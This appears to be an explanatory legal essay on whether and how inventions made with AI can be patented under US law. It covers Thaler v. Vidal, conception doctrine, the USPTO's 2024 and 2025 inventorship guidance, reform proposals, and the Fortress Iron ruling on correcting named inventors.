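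The distinction matters for the chemist in version 2 of the paint example, who took a candidate mixture and changed its proportions. Suppose an old patent disclosed the same ingredients in a range of ratios that included hers. Under a line of cases that *Pfizer* followed, finding the best ratio within a known range is usually obvious unless that ratio produces an unexpected result. But if nothing in the prior art suggested that these ingredients would keep paint from freezing, her claim could survive even if a technician could have run all her tests.

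### Why hard work does not help

Michel wrote that "the converse is equally true": how someone arrived at an invention cannot make it patentable if the prior art would have suggested it with a reasonable likelihood of success. He added that a technique can take much time, money and effort and still be routine. The trial judge had been impressed that Pfizer gave up its investment in the maleate salt to switch to such a rare one, but Michel gave this no weight.

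Patent law has no "sweat of the brow" rule that rewards an inventor's labor, as the law professor Dan Burk explains in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine* (2021). But courts do treat other people's failed attempts and a long-felt need as evidence that an invention was not obvious. If skilled people wanted a solution and could not find it, an ordinary worker probably would not have found it either. In *Millennium* the court counted the long-felt need for a better form of bortezomib in the patent's favor, and the 20 failed formulations help show that the need was real. An inventor's own long hours are weaker evidence, because she may simply have worked slowly.

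### Searches run by software

A software search is a manner of making an invention, so using software cannot by itself make a claim obvious. A rival also could not defeat the claim in version 2 by proving that the model needed only ten seconds, which is the same argument as the one about Otsuka's few months, but with a shorter time. The answer on obviousness must be the same in all three versions of the paint example because they differ only in how the chemist found the mixture. Version 3 has an inventorship problem, but inventorship is a separate requirement.

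In *Life Technologies*, the crucial clue came from a computer comparison. The case is an imperfect precedent for AI, though, because other researchers had run the comparison and published it, so the inventors were using prior art that an examiner could also read. A model's private answer to one chemist is not available to the public.

Burk finds a closer parallel in hybridomas, cells that researchers make by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell. Nobody can foresee which antibody a given fusion will produce, so researchers may make hundreds of hybridomas and look for a good one. This unpredictability never prevented them from getting patents, and Burk argues that the unforeseen outputs of AI systems are no different. Romm's law-review note *Putting the Person in PHOSITA* (2021) also concludes that current obviousness law allows patents on inventions made with AI assistance.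 (PHOSITA is an abbreviation for the person of ordinary skill.) Romm adds that requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI could confuse the obviousness analysis and hold their inventions to an unfairly high standard.

These are commentators' views, and none of the decisions above on routine work, luck or long searches involved generative AI. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit cited *Honeywell* for the point that inventions discovered through routine testing may still be nonobvious, but it said it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance. Applying the rule to generative AI is therefore an inference from cases about other methods. The inference is strong because the courts' reasoning does not depend on which tool the inventor used.

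The inference protects the chemist only from arguments about her own use of the model. A rival could still argue that ordinary chemists had the same kind of model and would have asked it the same question as a matter of routine. Under *Honeywell*, the rival would have to show that those chemists had a reason to run the search and a reasonable expectation that it would succeed. Showing that the search was easy to run would not be enough.

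## Whether the clause can stand in for a human inventor

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, directly tested in court whether the manner-of-invention clause can make up for the lack of a human inventor. In July 2019 he filed two US patent applications, which Bloomberg Law's *US High Court Rejects Scientist’s AI as Patent Inventor Case* (2023) describes as covering a food container and a light beacon. He named DABUS, an AI system he had developed, as the sole inventor on both. In the space for the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention.

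Thaler said that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and that any skilled person could have made them from DABUS's output. The chemist in version 3 of the paint example could argue that she was the inventor, but Thaler gave up that argument from the start because the applications were test cases for a project that seeks patents on inventions with no human inventor.

Stephen Thaler signed the required inventor's statement on behalf of his AI system, DABUS, and filed another document that supposedly transferred DABUS's rights to him. The USPTO treated the patent applications as incomplete and asked him to name a valid inventor. He petitioned the agency to withdraw the request, lost, and sued. The Federal Circuit accepted his account of what DABUS had done for the appeal because the agency never disputed it, so the case is not evidence that DABUS invented anything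 unaided.

### Thaler's argument from section 103

Thaler argued that AI systems must qualify as inventors because otherwise patentability would depend on the manner in which an invention was made. Abbott (2023), who had argued Thaler's appeal, made a fuller case for this reading of the clause in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee ten months after the decision. He pointed out that although the clause appears in a section about obviousness, its reference to patentability is not limited to that requirement.

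Suppose an engineer and an AI system separately come up with the same container, and the prior art, drawings and claims are the same for both. The engineer can get a patent but the AI system's owner can't, and the only difference is how each container came about. If the USPTO refuses the owner's application for that reason, it seems to do exactly what the clause forbids.

Abbott also relied on the clause's history. Congress wanted people to be able to patent the results of a mechanical search through possibilities, and an AI system carries out such a search. In his view, the Federal Circuit "effectively resurrected" the flash-of-genius test by refusing patents on anything a machine conceives.

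### The court's answer

Judge Stark, writing for all three judges, began with section 100(f), which defines an inventor as an "individual". The Patent Act does not define that word, so he relied on a 2012 case about a different statute, in which the Supreme Court held that "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise.

Stark found no such indication in the Patent Act. Congress used "himself" and "herself" for an inventor but never "itself". It also required inventors to swear to what they believe. Stark did not decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, but he noted that Thaler had submitted DABUS's statement himself. Thaler pointed out that section 101 offers patents to "whoever invents", and that "whoever" can include companies. Stark replied that the same sentence makes patents subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor.

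In one paragraph, he gave two reasons why the clause cannot stand in for a human inventor. First, he wrote that section 103 "is not about inventorship", citing *Graham* and *Honeywell* for the view that the clause concerns routine testing and flashes of genius. Second, he wrote that a provision on how an invention is made "does not trump a provision that specifically addresses who may be an inventor".

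Thaler had also argued that patents on AI output would encourage innovation and disclosure. Stark called this speculative and said it could not override clear wording. He added that the court was "not confronted today" with whether "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI" qualify for patents. The ruling covers an application that names only a machine as inventor, so it does not settle version 2 of the paint example, or even version 3 if the chemist names herself.

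The Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case on October 20, 2022, and Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court the following March, according to the Supreme Court docket, *No. 22-919* (2023). McCarter & English's *End of Line Supreme Court Deletes AI Inventorship* lists the law professor Lawrence Lessig among Thaler's supporters. The digital-rights group EFF thought the USPTO was right to reject the applications and called Thaler's campaign misguided. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on April 24, 2023, which left the Federal Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The Congressional Research Service describes the holding as settled law nationwide.

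### Does the clause's place in section 103 limit it?

Stark's statement that section 103 is not about inventorship is the weaker part of his answer. He assumed the limit that Abbott disputes and did not discuss the limiting words that the drafters removed in 1951. A sentence's placement in a statute is evidence of what it covers, but legislators sometimes put a general rule in an odd place.

The revisers' note is better evidence for the court's reading because it ties the clause to nonobviousness. Abbott's testimony quotes the note's words about long toil and flashes of genius but omits that limit.

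The distinction between how an invention was made and who made it is a stronger argument, because it holds even if the clause applies to every patentability requirement. The Federal Circuit had already held that corporations and governments cannot be inventors. If the inventor's identity were part of the manner of making, a company could name itself as the inventor of whatever its laboratory produced and rely on the clause to defend the patent.

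Thaler's reading also has a practical problem, because the clause can only remove a reason for refusing a patent, and he needed it to establish an inventor, an owner and a link between them. Someone has to own the patent, and Abbott accepts that an AI system "is not a legal person and cannot own property", so DABUS had no rights to transfer to Thaler.

The example of the two identical containers is harder to dismiss. Supporters of the clause wanted the USPTO and the courts to stop asking what happened in an inventor's mind. But conception happens in someone's mind, and under *Thaler* it can still decide whether a container gets a patent. Patent law, however, has always treated identical things differently depending on where they came from, which is why someone who copies the engineer's container can't patent it.

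Abbott's claim that *Thaler* revived the flash-of-genius test goes too far. Under that test, patient experiment could count against an inventor. *Thaler* requires only that the inventor be a person, so it does not rule out a chemist who tests 500 mixtures and conceives the winning one herself.

### Does it matter that the definition is newer?

Congress wrote the clause in 1952 and did not define "inventor" until 2011. When two provisions conflict, courts often prefer the later and more specific one, which would favor the definition. Thaler could reply that Congress was probably not thinking about AI in 2011, and that a definition written for other purposes should not narrow a broad rule that was almost 60 years old.

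Both arguments from the dates are weak. Congress reenacted the clause in the same 2011 law that added the definition, so in their current form the two provisions are equally old. The definition also confirmed a rule that courts already applied, that inventors must be human. In a 1993 case about a corporation, the Federal Circuit wrote that "only natural persons can be 'inventors'". Stark cited that decision and said its reasoning did not depend on a corporation being a group of people.

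### The first person to recognize the invention

Some scholars have argued from the clause that a human can be the inventor of what an AI system produced. As Dornis (2020) describes their reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, courts uphold patents on accidental discoveries, and the clause means that an inventor needs no creative spark. The first person to recognize that an AI system's output solves the problem should therefore count as its inventor.

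Dornis, a law professor, thinks this workaround contradicts the rest of patent law. The clause freed inventors from having to show a flash of genius, but they must still have formed a definite idea of the complete invention, and a person who reads the finished idea on a screen did not form it. His example is the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush, which was designed by an earlier AI system of Thaler's. Thaler gave the system information about existing toothbrushes and left it to find a new design. The patent application named Thaler as the inventor, which Dornis considers wrong under a strict reading of the law.

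He also warns that applicants would have a reason to put false names on the patent register, and that colleagues could end up in expensive disputes over who noticed the answer first. Recognizing the value of an output may sometimes take real skill, but whether that recognition can amount to conception is a question about inventorship that the clause doesn't help answer.

### Proposals to change the statute

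Abbott asked the Senate subcommittee to amend the Patent Act so that nobody could be denied a patent because of how an invention was discovered. That wording is so close to the existing clause that it might change nothing on its own. A court could again say that how an invention was discovered is a separate question from who invented it. But Abbott also wanted the law to allow AI systems as inventors and to give the patent to the system's owner.

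He compared this to the old rule that the owner of a cow owns her calf. Naming the machine would tell the public where the invention came from and stop people from taking credit for work they had not done. It would not be for the machine's benefit, since in his view AI has no interests of its own. He considered it acceptable but inferior to treat the AI's user as the inventor or to name no inventor at all.

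In the law review IDEA (2026), the patent attorneys Jorge Goldstein and David Holman later supplied the wording that Abbott's testimony lacked. They suggest replacing "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor. They would also repeal section 115, which requires applicants to name the inventor and submit an oath, and let any legal or equitable owner of an invention apply for the patent. These changes would affect the provisions Stark relied on. The draft wording does not settle who owns an invention that only a machine conceived.

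The attorneys Goldstein and Holman are mainly worried about drugs. In one of their examples, from 2025, researchers used AI to generate nearly 30 million candidate structures for antibiotics. They selected 22 to make and test, and one compound was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had not known that compound's structure before the AI generated it. Goldstein and Holman argue that if a court found that the AI had supplied part of the conception, the patent would name the wrong inventors and nobody could correct it. They cite a 2026 case in which the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid because the owner could not find a missing human inventor. An owner could easily find an AI system, but the law would not allow the owner to add it as an inventor.

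Abbott warned the Senate that the United States would fall behind major foreign markets, which he expected to allow such patents. Those markets have mostly not done so. The Congressional Research Service reports that appeals bodies in the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and the European Patent Office all ruled against Thaler. South Africa granted him a patent, but its law does not define "inventor" and its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the substantive requirements. The IDEA article favors reform but acknowledges that most countries take the American position. It argues that some may change their position.

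### What patents on AI-generated inventions would achieve

The economic question is whether the public would gain more from these patents than it would lose. To answer it, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman imagine a machine that produces patentable inventions at no cost, then go through the usual reasons for granting patents (*AI-Generated Inventions*, 2023).

The best-known reason for granting patents is that they reward people for inventing. It is the weakest reason here because a machine needs no reward, but someone still has to pay to build the machine and might not do so if anyone could copy what it produces. De Rassenfosse and colleagues ask whether a patent on the machine itself would be enough incentive, and conclude that nobody knows. A separate patent on every output could also give the owner a reward far larger than the cost of building the machine.

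Dornis is more confident that the output needs protection. If a company builds an AI system for discovering drugs, and rivals can freely copy every drug the system finds, customers will not pay much for it and the company cannot recover what it spent. Much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. This seems right for products that are easy to copy, but a customer may still pay well for a system whose output it can keep secret or sell before its rivals catch up. Dornis concedes that there is too little research on the AI industry to say how much protection it needs.

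The case is stronger for inventions that cost a lot to bring to market. Whether a person or an AI found a drug, a company may not pay for clinical trials if competitors can sell the same drug as soon as the trials succeed. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite figures from before 1980, when the US government usually kept the patents on research it had funded and would not license them exclusively. Companies had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30 percent where the government let companies keep the rights. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since companies would have been most eager to keep the rights to inventions they already expected to sell.

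Patents also make inventions easier to trade. An owner who describes a secret invention to a possible buyer risks that the buyer will use it without paying, and a patent reduces that risk. This could matter more with AI, because a company that is good at building machines that invent may have no factories or sales staff.

The machines are attractive because they invent cheaply, but this could also let their owners build up enormous collections of patents, many of them on inventions of little value. Other companies would then have to find and license overlapping rights before they could sell a product, and firms that make nothing could buy patents just to demand settlements. After weighing all this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues find only an "uneasy case" for allowing the patents, and say it is difficult to be definite.

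On their reasoning, the answer depends heavily on the product. The mixture in version 3 of the paint example needs little more than a few laboratory tests before the company can sell it, so the public would gain little from a patent on it. But a drug that a machine found just as easily might never reach patients without a patent. Abbott mentions that, instead of a patent, the government could protect the investment in a drug by giving the company exclusive rights to sell it once regulators approve it, though he presents this as an option for the distant future.

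### A weaker right

Dornis would give AI-generated inventions weaker protection than a full patent. He bases his proposal on the "petty patent", or utility model, which countries including Germany, Japan and China offer for smaller advances. This protection usually lasts no more than ten years, and he thinks even that might be too long for inventions that cost so little. The patent office would not check novelty or nonobviousness in advance, so an owner who sued would have to prove that the right was valid. A rival who independently came up with the same invention could keep using it.

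He would give this right to whoever controls the use of the AI system, rather than to its developer or owner. His rule differs greatly from Abbott's when people rent AI over the internet. Suppose the chemist in version 3 used a model that belongs to a technology company. That company would own the paint additive under Abbott's default rule unless a contract said otherwise, while her employer would own it under Dornis's. Dornis's rule seems more practical, because the paint company knows what the mixture is worth and the technology company may not know it exists. The technology company can still get its share by charging more for the model.

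De Rassenfosse and colleagues accept that a separate system might be best in theory but expect it to fail in practice, because applicants would say a human made the invention to avoid getting a weaker right. When the USPTO began giving business-method patent applications an extra review in 2000, applicants rewrote theirs to avoid it. The three also fear that other industries would lobby for special treatment. A shorter patent could violate an international treaty that requires patents to last at least 20 years, though a right that is not legally a patent might avoid the problem.

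The objection about gaming is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to current law, under which an AI-generated invention gets no patent. The chemist in version 3 can name herself as the inventor, and the examiner will usually believe her. She has little reason to disclose that an AI generated the invention and accept a ten-year right if she can get 20 years by keeping quiet.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore suggest making the weaker right voluntary. An owner could ask the patent office to certify a machine as a reliable source of patentable inventions. Later patents on its output would come faster but might expire sooner, and the owner could still send the best inventions through ordinary examination. This gives applicants a reason to be honest, but it could also make it easier to build up the huge patent collections that de Rassenfosse and colleagues worry about.

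### What Congress is considering

No bill pending in late 2026 appears to allow patents without a human inventor. In January, the Congressional Research Service mentioned legislation on inventorship only as something Congress could consider, and the bills it named concerned eligibility. The patent reform bill that Holland & Knight (2026) described in July also concerns eligibility. It would replace the exceptions that courts have added to section 101 with a list written by Congress. Any bill that this Congress has not passed will expire in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

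## Who counts as the inventor when a person uses AI

The manner-of-invention clause does not remove the need for an inventor, so a patent on something found with AI depends on whether a human conceived it. The Patent Act does not define conception. Courts worked out its meaning in disputes between people, usually over who had an idea first or who deserved a share of the credit, and did not have to consider machine contributors.

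### A specific, settled idea

The leading case concerns AZT, the first approved drug for HIV. In late 1984, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome tested it and other compounds on two mouse viruses of the same general type as HIV. AZT did well, and by February 6, 1985, the company had drafted a patent application on using it to treat people. The company had not tested it on live HIV, so it sent a coded sample to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Samuel Broder and Hiroaka Mitsuya ran such tests. Broder called on February 20 to report that AZT was active against the virus.

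The company's patents named five of its own employees as inventors. Two generic manufacturers, Barr and Novopharm, argued that the NIH scientists were inventors too. This mattered commercially because each joint inventor normally owns a share of the whole patent and can license it without the others' consent, and Barr already had a license from the government.

Judge Mayer (1994), in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*, rejected the argument for five of the six patents. He explained that conception requires "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must include every feature of the claim and be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. The inventor of a new chemical must know its structure and a way to make it.

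The inventor does not have to know that the idea will work. Barr and Novopharm wanted to show that tests on mouse viruses were a poor guide to HIV, which would mean the company's scientists had only a hope until Broder called. Mayer held that an inventor's confidence and reasons for choosing an approach are irrelevant. The draft application already named the drug, the doses and how to give it to patients. Broder and Mitsuya used considerable skill, and very few others could have interpreted the results, but they were confirming an idea that other people had completed, a step patent lawyers call reduction to practice.

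Sometimes an inventor cannot complete the idea until an experiment succeeds, so conception and reduction to practice happen at the same moment. In a 1991 case involving the company Amgen, scientists claimed to have conceived a piece of DNA before they knew its sequence. The Federal Circuit found that they had not conceived it until their experiments revealed the sequence.

The sixth AZT patent covered using the drug to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Broder had reported such a rise from a study of patients in July 1985, and the trial judge thought it an obvious consequence of stopping the virus. Mayer sent this patent back for more evidence. He reasoned that conception depends on what these particular inventors had in mind, not on what an ordinary worker could have thought of, which is the test for obviousness. Judge Lourie dissented on this point,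 comparing Mayer's approach to counting the use of aspirin for pain and the way aspirin relieves pain as separate inventions.

Lourie's objection makes commercial sense, since apparently nobody could use AZT on these patients without raising their T-cell counts. But Mayer's approach fits the rule that inventorship is decided separately for each claim, and it means that a person can be the inventor of one claim but not of a closely related one.

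### Help from other people

An inventor may rely heavily on other people's ideas and help. The Federal Circuit confirmed in *Shatterproof Glass v. Libbey-Owens Ford* (1985) that inventors can "use the services, ideas, and aid of others". The USPTO traces this principle to *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), a Supreme Court decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph. The Court saw no difference between an inventor who got information from books and one who got it by talking to scientists. The Federal Circuit quoted that passage with approval in *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997).

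Those decisions protect people who gather information and then complete the idea themselves. Someone who receives the finished solution has a weaker claim to being the inventor. USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) cites a 2018 case about a dog harness. VerHoef had recognized that the harness needed some way to connect its cord to the dog's toes, and Lamb suggested how. The Federal Circuit held that VerHoef was not the sole inventor and refused to endorse the theory that he deserved sole credit for keeping "intellectual domination" over the project.

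### Recognizing an unexpected result

An inventor also has to recognize what she has made. In *Invitrogen v. Clontech* (2005), the Federal Circuit wrote that an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not a conception. Two older decisions, *Heard v. Burton* (1964) and *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), also required inventors to appreciate the invention. If a laboratory makes a new substance in January but only realizes in June that the substance is new, the laboratory conceived it in June.

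These cases require an inventor to recognize the invention, but they concern people who recognized something they had made themselves. They therefore do not support the scholars who would treat the first person to recognize an AI system's output as its inventor. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that people who get an invention from someone else do not conceive it by appreciating what it is. Similarly, under plant patent law, a person who spots a unique plant and propagates it must also have contributed to creating it.

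Recognition matters more when a claim covers the unexpected result. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), an inventor had hoped that a genetically altered yeast would produce certain particles, but the claim specified their size and how fast they settled. The Federal Circuit held that this hope did not amount to conception of particles with those properties. The same reasoning could help someone who uses AI. Suppose a chemist tests a mixture that a model generated to keep paint from freezing, and she discovers that it also keeps paint from peeling. She has a good case for being the inventor of a method of preventing peeling, because the model's output did not include that use.

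A researcher can also get credit for what he does with a computer's results. In *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a scientist named Freeman used BLAST, an automated tool that searches for similar biological sequences, and then ran experiments showing that several types of tumor carry a protein called PD-L1. The Federal Circuit held that Freeman was a joint inventor of a cancer treatment built on that discovery, although others had thought of the treatment. But human co-inventors supplied the rest of the idea.

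### The 2024 guidance

The USPTO first tried to apply these rules to AI on February 13, 2024, after an executive order from President Biden. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. Under the Pannu factors, each person must:

- contribute in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention; and
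- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

The mention of reduction to practice is misleading. The USPTO explained that it refers only to inventions like Amgen's DNA, where the idea is not complete until the experiment succeeds. Building or testing someone else's invention does not make a person an inventor.

Courts had used these factors to decide whether one human should share credit with another. The USPTO applied them to a person working alone with an AI system and required that person to contribute significantly to every claim. Merely posing a problem to the system did not make someone an inventor, nor did owning or overseeing it, but a person could qualify through the way she wrote a prompt to draw out a particular solution.

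The agency illustrated this with two engineers, Ruth and Morgan, who ask an imaginary AI system called Puerto5 to design a transaxle (a combined transmission and axle) for a remote-control car. *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024), a set of USPTO slides, covers three possible claims.

| Claim | What Ruth and Morgan did | Are they the inventors? |
|---|---|---|
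| 1. A transaxle with a two-part casing and a transmission fastened inside | Asked for "an original design", read the output and agreed that it should work | No |
| 2. The same transaxle with a steel casing | Morgan built the design exactly as drawn and chose steel, a common material for these parts | No |
| 3. A transaxle with a long casing that splits horizontally near the top, and a clip to hold the transmission | Asked for alternatives, experimented with one and created a different design, including a clip of Morgan's own | Yes |

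Adding a detail to an AI system's design does not always make a person an inventor. In claim 2, Morgan chose the steel, but anyone in the trade might have done so, and the AI system had supplied the rest.

A second example, the USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, is closer to the chemist's work. In it, researchers pick drug candidates from an AI system's output and then synthesize a modified version of one.

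The 2024 approach had a theoretical weakness. A joint inventor can supply only part of an idea because another inventor supplies the rest, and together they have conceived all of it. When a person works with a machine, there is no other inventor, so the USPTO was willing to accept a claim if its only human contributor had made a significant contribution, even though the rest of the idea came from a machine, which the law does not recognize as capable of conception.

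### The 2025 guidance

On November 28, 2025, the USPTO rescinded all of the 2024 guidance. It reasoned that an AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor, so a lone human using an AI system raises no question of joint inventorship. The Pannu factors still apply when several people work on an invention, with or without AI. A person working alone must meet the ordinary test of conception from *Burroughs Wellcome*.

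The agency views AI systems as instruments. To support this view, it quotes *Shatterproof Glass* on taking ideas from others, and it concludes that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools.

The new guidance is probably friendlier to applicants in practice, as lawyers sometimes say, because examiners no longer have to weigh the human's share against the machine's. But its formal standard for a lone inventor is higher. The 2024 test required a significant contribution, whereas she must now have known every element of the claim clearly enough that only ordinary skill was needed to carry out the invention. Whether she meets this standard depends on whether elements she learned from the AI count as part of her own conception.

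Under both versions, the bar on naming an AI system as an inventor also affects applicants who file abroad first. If the foreign application names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the later US application can rely on the foreign filing date only if it names the person as the sole inventor. If the foreign application names only an AI system, the US application cannot rely on that date.

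### In whose mind did the idea form?

The 2025 guidance covers two pages of the Federal Register and contains no worked examples, so it does not revisit Ruth and Morgan. It describes AI systems as tools used by "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes that a human conceived the invention, when that would be the fact in dispute. If the tool supplied the complete idea, either the user conceived the invention by reading the output or nobody did.

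*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) calls the laboratory-tool approach a legal fiction used to avoid facing what AI systems already do. The criticism is fair when it concerns complete ideas, because a scientist who sees something through a microscope still has to work out what to do about it, while a language model can give her that answer.

The argument that the chemist conceives the mixture by reading the answer starts from the word "mind". Once she has read it, she has a definite idea of the whole mixture in her mind, can describe it in detail and needs only ordinary skill to make it. Her reasons for choosing it are irrelevant under *Burroughs Wellcome*. No other person has a better claim to be the inventor.

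But conception, as Dornis argued, means *forming* an idea, not just knowing it. If the chemist found a complete formula in her late uncle's unpublished notebook, she would know every detail but would not be the inventor, even if the notebook were not prior art. Her uncle would be the inventor, whereas a model's output has no such person behind it. Still, the statute requires someone to have invented the thing, so the chemist would not become the inventor of a model's output just because nobody else qualified.

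A better argument for the user comes from inventions like Amgen's DNA, whose structure the scientists did not know until an experiment revealed it. They still counted as its inventors from that moment. A chemist could say that running a model is also an experiment, and that she conceived the mixture when the result appeared on her screen. This argument is strong if she designed the search but weak if she only typed one sentence, because an experimenter normally has to decide what to test and how, and make sense of the result.

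No court had ruled on the USPTO's approach by mid-November 2026, so the older cases are the best guide. They favor the view that at least the decisive part of an idea must originate with the inventor. But the courts in all of those cases were comparing one person's contribution with another's, so a court could find that they don't control when the other contributor is an AI.

### The three versions of the paint example

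In version 1, the chemist is the inventor because she chose the ingredients and ratio before she used the language model, and her notes can prove it. The model's help with the writing does not change this, unless the model adds claims to something she had not thought of.

Version 2 is a harder case, but she is probably the inventor there as well. She altered one of the model's 40 candidates after testing it, much as Ruth and Morgan, in their third claim, started from the AI system's design and arrived at a different one. She also knew every element of the altered mixture before she claimed it, which matters under the 2025 guidance, and *Shatterproof Glass* allows an inventor to take the starting point from elsewhere.

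Her position depends on what she changed and what she claims. If she only rounded the model's ratio to a convenient number, the change is more like choosing steel. A broad claim to the same ingredients in any ratio could also cause difficulty, because it would include the model's original mixture, and her testing may have added nothing to that general idea. A narrower claim to her own proportions would be safer, although applicants usually want the broadest claim they can get.

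For version 3, where she typed only the goal and the model named the mixture and its ratio, there are two possible answers.

She is not the inventor if conception requires the decisive idea to originate with her. She contributed a goal, which is not enough under *Burroughs Wellcome*, and the USPTO's 2024 examples would have led to the same result. Making and testing the mixture do not help her. The NIH scientists ran tests that hardly anyone else could have run, but they did not become inventors of AZT's use against HIV, because the idea was already complete. The idea for the model's mixture was likewise complete before she reached the laboratory.

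A person who uses AI is the inventor if it is enough to be the only person who ever had the complete idea in mind. The 2025 guidance can support this view, because it treats the model as an instrument and accepts that instruments generate ideas. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the true ones, so an examiner would probably never ask whether she qualifies.

The first answer is more likely to prevail in court. The second would let almost anyone who reads an AI system's output count as its inventor, which would largely remove the requirement that a human invent. It would also mean that Stephen Thaler could have avoided his defeat in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) by reading what his system produced and naming himself as the inventor.

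### What happens when a patent names the wrong inventors

A mistake in naming the inventors can invalidate a patent. Section 256 of the Patent Act lets owners fix many such mistakes after the patent issues. The USPTO can correct the names if everyone involved applies together, and a court can order a correction after "notice and hearing of all parties concerned". Since 2011, owners have not had to show that the mistake was innocent.

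The Federal Circuit limited this remedy on April 2, 2026, in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*. Fortress's owner and an employee came up with a railing panel with vertical cables, and two men at a Chinese company, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress's two patents named only its own people as inventors. When Fortress sued a competitor, it had to concede that Lin and Huang were joint inventors. It found Lin and added him to the patents, but Huang had left his job years earlier without a forwarding address, as IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) recounts.

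Fortress asked the court to add Huang without the other omitted inventor. Judge Lourie, writing for the panel, refused. According to *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (Schmitz, 2026), the panel reasoned that an omitted inventor is plainly a "party concerned" and so must have notice and a chance to be heard. It also reasoned that section 256 protects a patent from this kind of error only if the owner can correct it, which implies that an uncorrectable error makes the patent invalid. Fortress also argued that naming one true inventor should be enough, since section 101 offers a patent to "whoever invents". Lourie answered that "whoever" does not mean "less than all".

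In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed on May 4, Fortress Iron objected that Huang had nothing left to protect, because his employer owned his rights under Chinese law and had transferred them to Fortress. The company argued that, under the panel's reasoning, any inventor who had signed away all his rights could still destroy the patent by refusing to be named, perhaps after moving to a competitor. That would be an odd result, but the panel had not gone so far as to recognize a right to refuse, and a requirement to hear from an inventor does not necessarily give him a veto.

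The petition also disclosed that Fortress had found Huang after it lost. Fortress had asked the USPTO to add him to the patents, but the agency had not yet done so when the company filed the petition.

### Could an idea from AI sink a whole patent?

Several law firms saw the Fortress case as a warning for companies that use AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) considers a hypothetical lawsuit over a patent that names human inventors, in which internal documents show that an AI system conceived the invention by itself. Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang in time, but this owner would have no missing inventor to find, and the firm sees no apparent way to save the patent.

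Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* argues that if an AI system could contribute to conception in a way the law recognized, leaving it off the patent would be as fatal as leaving off Huang.

The premise of that argument is false under current law, because *Thaler* settled that an AI system is not an inventor. When Judge Lourie required a patent to name all the inventors, he meant all the people who invented something, so an applicant who leaves out an AI system has not omitted an inventor. *Fortress Iron* therefore creates no new risk for an invention that a human conceived with a model's help.

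Crowell's example is different because no human conceived anything. Calling the model a tool does not solve that problem. The named person is not an inventor, and if the owner removed her name, the patent would name no inventor. Section 256, as Behrooz and Murray quote it in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties Underscores Limits of Section 256 Relief*, also treats "naming persons who are not inventors" as an error, but this one cannot be corrected. Crowell's conclusion is right for such a patent, although a court could reach it without *Fortress Iron*, since section 101 requires someone to have invented the claimed invention.

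A mixed patent is more common and less clear. Suppose the chemist conceived claims 1 to 9 and the model alone came up with claim 10. A challenger could quote the USPTO's 2024 guidance, under which inventorship was improper in any patent with even one claim that lacked a significant human contribution. But under the same guidance, examiners were to reject only the affected claims, and applicants were to cancel or amend them. Also, under Section 253 of the Patent Act, one invalid claim does not invalidate the others.

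The better view is that only claim 10 is invalid. The patent correctly names the chemist, who is an inventor of the other nine claims, and unlike the patent in *Fortress Iron*, it omits no actual inventor. The list of inventors therefore contains no error that could invalidate those nine claims.

### The people who built the model

*Fortress Iron* matters more directly when a patent leaves out a human inventor. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (2025) describes a hypothetical researcher who finds a drug using a model that someone else trained specifically to design molecules. If that developer contributed to the conception, the developer is a joint inventor and co-owns the patent, even if the two have never met. The USPTO had already written in 2024 that a person who designs or trains an AI system to draw out a particular solution to a specific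 problem could be an inventor.

The risk that a model's developer is a joint inventor is small for general-purpose models. The developer does not know what problem a chemist will type in, and *Burroughs Wellcome* describes a joint invention as the product of people "working together to solve the problem addressed". Joint inventors need not work in the same place or at the same time, but selling someone a tool is not normally working together. The risk increases if a paint company hires a specialist to build a model for its freezing problem, and the specialist chooses which ingredients the model can consider. The company should ask whether the specialist is an inventor, and should keep the specialist's current address.

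### Proving who conceived it

In court, a patent is presumed valid, and a challenger who says that it names the wrong inventors must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. IPWatchdog points out that a poor record can therefore protect a patent. If the documents don't show who had the idea, the challenger can't prove that it wasn't the named inventor.

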